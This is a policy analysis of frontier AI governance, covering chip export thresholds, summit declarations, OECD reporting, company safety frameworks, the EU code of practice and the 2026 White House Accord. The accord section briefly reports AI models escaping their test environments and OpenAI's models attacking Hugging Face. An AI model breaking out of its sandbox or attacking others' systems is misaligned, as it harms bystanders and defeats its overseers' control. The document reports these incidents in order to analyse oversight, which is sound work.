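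Keeping the criteria secret makes that sort of gaming harder, and the United States has done so for its voluntary review of models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) explains that an executive order of June 2026 allows officials to classify the benchmarking that identifies a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. In August the administration discussed the framework with leading AI companies and decided not to publish it. Reports describe the covered models as closed-source systems that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present a "national-security risk". Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework.

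A relative term such as "state of the art" never goes out of date, but it drops a model from coverage once better ones appear, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. The threshold's secrecy is a bigger problem for a rule that other countries might adopt, because a South Korean or Canadian government that wanted to match the American threshold would not know what to copy. A small developer also cannot tell whether the framework will cover its next model.

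Revenue is a fair guide to which developers can afford compliance, though it indicates little about how dangerous their models are. SB 53 places basic duties on any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Companies already calculate their revenue, and counting affiliates stops them from avoiding the heavier duties by putting their models in a subsidiary with no sales. But a laboratory funded by investors could avoid those duties while training frontier models for years, because it would have no revenue.

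### Chip performance

An exporter needs a threshold that it can apply to a single component from a data sheet. BIS uses total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × (peak tera multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, where "dense" means without a shortcut that skips zeros. This figure already includes the 2, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses 15,832. The chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP, so the score doesn't depend on which of these precisions the manufacturer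 advertises.

Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) puts the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the same category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. Without this density test, a designer could sell one powerful chip as several small ones.

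The 2022 limit that Nvidia designed around also covered the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links and left the processor almost unchanged, so BIS dropped the link test. TPP still does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, which often determines how quickly a model answers its users. BIS included bandwidth in a separate threshold in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the infrastructure vendor Introl, gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips named in the rule, has a TPP of 20,919. The limit is less than half a percent higher, which suggests that officials chose the chip first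 and then set the limit.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

A per-chip limit does not restrain a customer who rents thousands of chips in another country. In November 2026 BIS therefore set a limit on the total, which it said was meant to keep customers from using remote access to get round its controls on shipments (BIS 2026). Sellers need a licence to supply a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China and certain other countries access to chips whose aggregate TPP exceeds 12 million.

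At 15,832 per chip, 758 H100s would exceed the limit of 12 million. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72, would also exceed it. Estimating training time requires converting the limit to FLOP per second. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 teraFLOP per second, or a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of the peak, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

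| Job | One site at the limit, 16-bit | One site at the limit, 8-bit | Ten such sites, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| Training, 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 19 days | 4 days |
| Training, 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 193 days | 39 days |
| Training, 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 386 days |

The 8-bit column shows that the two kinds of threshold treat precision differently. Halving the precision doubles the number of operations per second but leaves TPP unchanged, while the EU and California count operations regardless of precision.

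In either column, a single site at the limit is too small for frontier training. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for that purpose. The drafters of the 2023 US order were looking for single, very large training runs, and they required only reports, on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, enough to finish a 10²⁶ run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. It is also more than 130 times the new limit, which carries a licence requirement.

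The limit applies to each data centre, not each tenant, so a Chinese developer could rent slightly less than 12 million TPP at each of ten sites. If the ten worked together on one training run, they would probably count as one site, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", whether the links are physical or digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that share only a customer do not seem to meet that description, so the developer could use them for separate jobs, such as trying ten designs for its next model or generating data to train it. It is less clear whether the rule would add up ten sites that each trained a copy of the model and exchanged updates over the internet every few hours.

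Splitting, however, does not scale well. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented clusters Chinese firms can use for frontier training amount to about 1.2 million H100s. Keeping all of that below the limit would take nearly 1,600 unlinked data centres.

Inference, the running of a finished model, needs far less compute than training. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token. Chips are less efficient at inference than at training. At an assumed 10% utilisation, a site at the limit would produce 375,000 tokens per second, or 32 billion a day, enough to give three million people 10,000 each. ChinaTalk considers the threshold low enough to catch large inference deployments. That is right for a service with tens of millions of heavy users, but a substantial business could still operate below the threshold.

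A single site could train the same model on another 10 billion tokens, as in the first row of the table, in under six hours. A customer can therefore download an open-weight model and fine-tune it for a new purpose without coming near the limit. The 12 million figure restrains building new frontier models much more than using existing ones.

### The customer's headquarters

A seller can add up compute only if it knows whose use to count. Under the November rule, a customer counts if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran (National Law Review, 2026). If a company in Shenzhen owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a cloud business in Singapore, the Singapore business counts as Chinese even if all its staff and servers are in Malaysia.

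The headquarters test suits remote access because the user's location means little when the chips are somewhere else. Companies also find it harder to move their headquarters than to open an account abroad, and a seller can apply the test without looking at what anyone runs on the chips. But because the test ignores how the chips are used, it is a crude guide to danger. A Chinese retailer's demand forecasting counts towards the 12 million, while computing by a criminal group behind a Belgian company does not. The rule also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips have never left the United States.

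Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say that some Chinese firms are already looking for ways around the test, such as using American and European data centres through local entities with no obvious ties to China. BIS anticipated part of this and expects sellers to obtain the data centre's checks on who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads this as extending the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. The test also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.

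BIS applies the headquarters test to a share of capacity as well as to a total. It interprets a control from 2023 as requiring a licence when a company from one of the listed countries uses more than half of a data centre's computing. A Chinese tenant with 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s exceeds the 50% limit but stays below 12 million TPP. A Chinese tenant with 10,000 of 100,000 H100s exceeds 12 million TPP but uses only 10% of the data centre's computing.

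Drafters can also decide which customers to trust by where they are headquartered. The Diffusion Rule gave its easiest terms to companies headquartered in listed allied countries, so a new shell company could not get those terms until it showed that it qualified. The November rule lists adversaries instead, so a shell company with hidden Chinese owners can rent chips until someone identifies them. BIS has tried to narrow that gap by presuming that a seller knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not or cannot identify its customers. The presumption does not help when the data centre answers every question but the ownership records are false.

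## Agreeing the text: declarations, principles and reporting between governments

The main texts that governments have negotiated on AI outside treaties contain no compute threshold or limit on chips. They include a set of principles, a code of conduct for companies and the declarations issued at summits. Their influence depends on whether officials, companies and legislators later use their wording.

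### Why governments choose texts that nobody can enforce

Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is easier to agree than hard law, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps states deal with uncertainty and compromise when they want different things. All these advantages apply to frontier AI. A minister can endorse a declaration without asking parliament. Nobody knows which dangerous capabilities will matter most in three years, but a government that has endorsed the wrong test can drop it without breaking the law.

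But soft promises are less credible than binding ones. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states, which already struggle to make their promises believable, often choose forms that make them less so. His explanation is that when a state breaks a binding promise, it loses reputation that its partners do not gain. Suppose making a deal binding would raise the chance of compliance from 60% to 70%, compliance is worth 20 to the parties together, and a state that breaks a binding deal loses 10 in reputation. The binding form brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the parties do better with the soft version.

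These invented numbers include only the benefits to the parties. If compliance also protects billions of people in other countries, as safety testing might, governments will choose softer rules than those people would want.

### How the wording affects conduct

A non-binding text can give people a common reference. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised the accompanying definition of an AI system in 2023. European legislators then used a close variant of the definition in the AI Act, as did the drafters of the Council of Europe's convention. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses a similar definition, of systems that "infer from inputs how to generate outputs". According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at the April 2026 meeting on overlapping AI rules considered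 the OECD's principles and definition among the closest things to a universal reference point. A shared definition doesn't restrain anyone, but it helps countries build on each other's rules.

Legislators can also turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. In October 2023 the G7 asked developers of advanced systems to test them adversarially, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. The AI Act, which the EU adopted the following year, requires developers to do this for models with systemic risk. European officials were working on both texts at once, so the G7 code may have influenced the Act or vice versa.

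Publishing a commitment exposes a company to criticism if it does not follow through. In May 2026 the French developer Mistral AI pledged to file a report on how it manages risk (OECD, 2026). On 19 November, Mistral was still missing from the OECD's public list of reports. No law required Mistral to file, but anyone can now compare the pledge with the list and ask why it hasn't.

### Testing before release, from text to text

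The OECD principles apply to all AI systems and do not single out frontier models. Under them, systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles do not call for testing before release.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023 asks organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems to combine internal tests with independent external ones, at several stages and particularly before deployment. Testers should check whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable offensive cyber operations or copy itself. Developers should also protect their model weights from theft. But the code sets no pass mark, and developers can choose their own external testers.

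Two days later, the Bletchley declaration mentioned testing only as part of frontier developers' responsibility for safety. All the G7 countries signed both texts that week, so the difference supports Kerry and colleagues' view that broader groups of countries agree on less.

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers became more precise about the purpose of testing. They agreed to work towards thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Examples included models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement. Companies made their own commitments at the same summit.

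The ministers had hoped to discuss proposals for those thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contains no thresholds but notes the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. A year later, the New Delhi declaration did not mention testing. Its closest provision recognises a voluntary collection of "tools, benchmarks and best practices" that anyone can adapt.

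| Text | Endorsed by | On testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 47 adherents by May 2024, including the EU | No specific request |
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | G7 | Internal and independent external tests for named dangers |
| Bletchley declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Responsibility for safety, including through testing |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Work towards thresholds for severe risk |
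| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries and organisations | Notes earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No mention |

The testing clause grew more precise until 2024 and then disappeared from the summit texts. The Hiroshima code still contains it, but G7 leaders have shown less interest in the code. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 Évian summit did not mention the Hiroshima process. The OECD had relaunched its reporting system less than three weeks earlier.

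### Refusal at Paris, agreement at New Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave less explanation, but Vice President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A White House official later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers US government technology.

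Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text and lists 89 endorsers. Other counts range from 88 in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

The endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk observes that this wording matches positions the Trump administration had already advanced. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In most of its seven policy areas, governments only "take note of" a voluntary charter, network or handbook. Their only promise to act is to remain committed to their "shared aspirations" and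 to look forward to turning them into concrete actions.

The governments had settled this language before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to member states on 10 February, has the same sentence on industry-led measures and hardly differs from the final version. The declaration's one-day delay therefore probably had more to do with collecting endorsements than with rewriting the text.

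The United Kingdom's signature is harder to explain. The country had refused to sign the Paris statement because it was too vague and too weak on national security, yet this declaration is at least as vague and never mentions national security. Perhaps its objections in 2025 were partly about staying close to Washington. It may also have decided that refusing to sign a second time would achieve nothing.

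On compute, the endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable and accessible to all countries. The declaration still allows American chip controls, because its charter on access is voluntary and promotes access "while respecting national laws", which presumably include export controls. The United States could therefore endorse wider access in February and tighten its limits on rented chips in November without contradicting the text.

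### Sixty reports on the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima code is the only one of these texts with a regular system for companies to report on what they do. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains that the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025. It covered subjects such as identifying risks, information security and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Nineteen organisations answered in the first round, as the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

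By 19 November 2026, the OECD's list had 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had filed in both years.

| Country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

All of the increase came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a simpler questionnaire in May. The number of reports from other countries was 25 in both years. A government holding the G7 presidency can evidently persuade companies at home to take part, but there is little sign yet that participation is spreading by itself.

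The total is also a poor measure of reporting on frontier models, because any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can file. The list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese organisation.

More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new questionnaire, and the OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September. By 19 November, fewer than half had a report on the list. Amazon had filed in 2025 but was among those without one. Some of the missing reports may be late. Even so, this is a poor result, because the pledge only required organisations to describe what they already did.

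The OECD reviewed the early reports in September 2025. Its press release, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, describes increasingly sophisticated methods for evaluating risk, including adversarial testing. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, adds that participants found reporting useful internally. This is plausible, since writing down its procedures may help a company find gaps in them.

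Both findings depend on what the companies chose to report. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them, and warns that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. A developer could run a careless external test, describe it well and be listed beside a competitor that spent months on its own. The reviewers can compare what companies disclose, but they cannot tell whether the code changed how any company tests its models.

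### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has separated the science from the diplomacy. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss how to respond. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July.

The panel found dozens of governance instruments of this kind in use, but called them fragmented and said they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". It described the institutions needed to assess models independently as embryonic. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

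The panel made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, argued that recommendations would politicise its work. Their caution makes it easier for hostile governments to accept the evidence, but it also leaves those governments free to do nothing about it. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke considers the panel useful only if it can balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. The panel plans a separate brief on how well governance instruments work, which could begin to fill the gap it identified.

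The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

The session's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

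- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Secretary-General Guterres had opened the meeting by naming safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations. Unlike his priorities, the four areas do not include red lines, and they also leave out testing before release.

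The consultations beforehand help to explain the difference. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is reasonable because most of them have no frontier developer to regulate but do have universities and hospitals that lack computing power. A text written to satisfy most governments will therefore tend to emphasise access.

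Some participants at a later expert meeting saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel has a three-year mandate, so it may still be working after the forum that was supposed to use its findings has ended.

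### More signatories, vaguer duties

The number of countries endorsing a summit text rose steadily from 28 at Bletchley to 87 at New Delhi, apart from a slight dip at Seoul. But over the same period, the governments stopped asking frontier developers for anything specific.

The number of countries involved explains only part of the decline. Almost as many countries signed at Seoul as at Bletchley, and they agreed on a more precise text. The G7 is still small, yet its leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their 2026 texts. American hostility to safety rules cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Paris statement was already vague and the United States did not sign it. The hosts' aims probably mattered too. France and India wanted investment and wider access to AI, and neither had much reason to spend its summit arguing about thresholds.

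Vague wording also weakens the commitment signatories make. Koremenos (2014) notes that lawyers often treat imprecise language as a sign that states did not intend to bind themselves. A government that ignored the New Delhi declaration could therefore say, with some justification, that it had never promised anything definite.

Whether a particular company could break such a text is a better measure of it than its signatures. A developer that released a powerful model without any external test would clearly depart from the Hiroshima code and arguably fall short of the responsibility that governments described at Bletchley. It would not breach the New Delhi declaration, because the measures there are voluntary and a developer may take none.

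Future hosts could keep a general declaration for everyone and attach a specific annex on testing for the governments willing to sign it. The annex would have fewer signatories, but if they included the United States, it would cover most of the leading developers.

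## Binding developers: safety frameworks, industry codes and accords

Governments can sign a declaration without any developer changing what it does. A norm usually becomes binding on a company in four stages. First, the company makes a public pledge. Second, it publishes a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Third, several developers accept a shared code, sometimes under the guidance of a public authority. Fourth, somebody outside the company gains the power to punish a breach. Most leading Western developers have published a framework, but few authorities can punish them for ignoring it.

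### From pledge to published framework

In July 2023 President Biden invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to make promises about safety. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they committed to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. They also committed to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The text did not define an adequate test, so even a cursory one could satisfy the commitment.

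The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish them before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The sixteen original signatories included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later. But each company set its own thresholds and could therefore choose how strict its commitment would be.

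By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The other eight faced no formal penalty. Google also faced none when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority under the commitments to decide who was right.

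### What a framework contains

A developer's safety framework first needs a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would call for stronger protection. In 2025, for example, Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a biological weapon.

The framework then sets out how staff will test for that ability. Good testers try to find the most a model can do, for example by using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. They also repeat the tests during training and leave a margin for improvements that users might discover later.

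If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of suspicious accounts and tighter security around the weights. A framework can change a developer's conduct even when nobody enforces it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, although it had not established that it had.

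The last element is a stopping condition, which specifies when the developer will withhold a model or halt its training. This is the hardest part to write, since it commits the company to losing money at some unknown future date. Companies do sometimes hold models back. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns in late September 2026. But choosing a delay when a problem arises is different from committing to one in advance.

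### How companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public disclosures of all sixteen signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

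A zero here means that a company had published nothing the scorers could credit. The company might still have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about how safe the weights are, but the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody can check.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development.

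The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers in the summer of 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, while Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The grades depend heavily on judgement, and a panel chosen by an industry group might have given higher ones.

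The gap between OpenAI's 83% and the best framework's 35% is not very surprising, because a developer can keep most of its promises and still be badly prepared. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, which were fairly easy to keep, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how good the companies' plans were.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act outlines what providers of models with systemic risk must do and leaves the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society commented. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply.

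The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it has to examine at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of human control over the model
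- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The provider decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept and adds a safety margin. It may proceed with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Independent external evaluators must take part in the evaluation, unless the provider can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find qualified ones. The provider then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release.

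Incident reports have separate deadlines. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a major cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

As at Seoul, the company sets its own level of acceptable risk. The difference is that a regulator receives the reasoning in full and can challenge it. Developers disagreed about whether this was tolerable:

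| Signed by August 2025 | Developers |
|---|---|
| The whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of smaller firms |
| The safety chapter only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta and the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach.

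A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to prove its compliance in some other way, and the Commission warned that non-signatories could expect more requests for information. Signatories can rely on the code until harmonised EU standards replace it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of a year's worldwide turnover, which is only about eleven days of sales. If a company earned more than that by skipping a test to release a product sooner, it could pay the maximum fine and still profit. Losing the right to sell the model in Europe is a more serious threat. By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how willing it is to use them.

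### A test of the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to regulate companies outside its borders without a treaty. A company that sells in Europe must follow EU rules there, and it may then follow them everywhere because running two systems costs more. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, the will to make strict ones, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product or process that is costly to divide by region.

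Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of a large market. Divisibility is more complicated. Training a model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one just for Europe. If the code leads the developer to test for biological risk during training, customers in Brazil and Japan also benefit. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected at least parts of the EU's rules to spread this way.

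By contrast, developers can easily vary access to a finished model by region. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that withheld the image-processing versions from people and companies based in the EU. A company can also release a product in Europe a few months late, or add a safeguard only for European accounts. A model that a developer uses purely for internal research may never enter the European market.

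Europe turned an American company practice, publishing safety frameworks, into a legal expectation, so influence ran at least partly from American developers to Europe. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and well before anyone had drafted the code. This timing makes the frameworks weaker evidence for Bradford than they seem from the fact that developers generally publish one for the whole world.

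Europe may still have some influence on American law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation that listed the EU code and several state laws among the foundations to build on. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of that proposal written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) suggests that Congress could borrow the code's disclosure requirements. She also points out that the code and the state laws differ in their definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. A company that follows the code everywhere would therefore still have to do extra work for California.

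The evidence supports a fairly weak Brussels effect. The code probably shapes how signatories test and document models that they sell worldwide, but it has less influence over models that a developer withholds from Europe. Convincing evidence of the effect would be a safety measure that American developers adopted because of the code and then applied to customers outside Europe. Most such evidence would be in unpublished reports to the AI Office.

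### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times, and neither did the heads of AMD and Palantir.

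*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how well they follow human intentions) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

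The first layer includes preventing models from breaking into other people's systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The most serious came in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised outside testing of their models. The accord adds an audit of the company itself. A tester might check whether a model could hack a bank, while an auditor checks whether the developer would notice if it did. A company could easily pass one of these checks and fail the other.

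The payments news site PYMNTS points out that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. Business Standard adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, agree with it on what to test, and keep the results private. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

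CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadlines make the accord more precise, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies still write the minimum standards that the auditors will apply.

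Turning the accord into law would not automatically solve that problem. OpenAI's June proposal included a compulsory annual audit, but Khan notes that the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year. She recommends that companies file unredacted versions of their reports with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over what the public may see. Anthropic's rival proposal would go further than OpenAI's by letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

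### When a broken promise breaks the law

American law can punish developers for breaking some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. If a developer told business customers that independent experts test every model before release, then skipped this testing to meet a deadline, the FTC could argue that customers chose the product partly because of that claim.

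The FTC has long used this reasoning against companies that break their own privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order requiring the company to change its practices, and large penalties follow if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order.

Deception is harder for the FTC to prove over a safety framework than over a privacy policy, because many of a framework's promises concern future events and contain words such as "intend" or "aim". A company that sincerely meant to pause in 2023 and openly changed its mind in 2026 did not necessarily deceive anyone. The law also protects consumers, and most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm have never bought anything from its developer. The FTC can also punish a practice as unfair if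 it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the harm is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. That might cover an AI agent that destroys a customer's files, but an attack on a bystander such as Hugging Face fits less easily.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it was investigating AI companies. Keith cites press reports that the inquiry had already been under way for months. It concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

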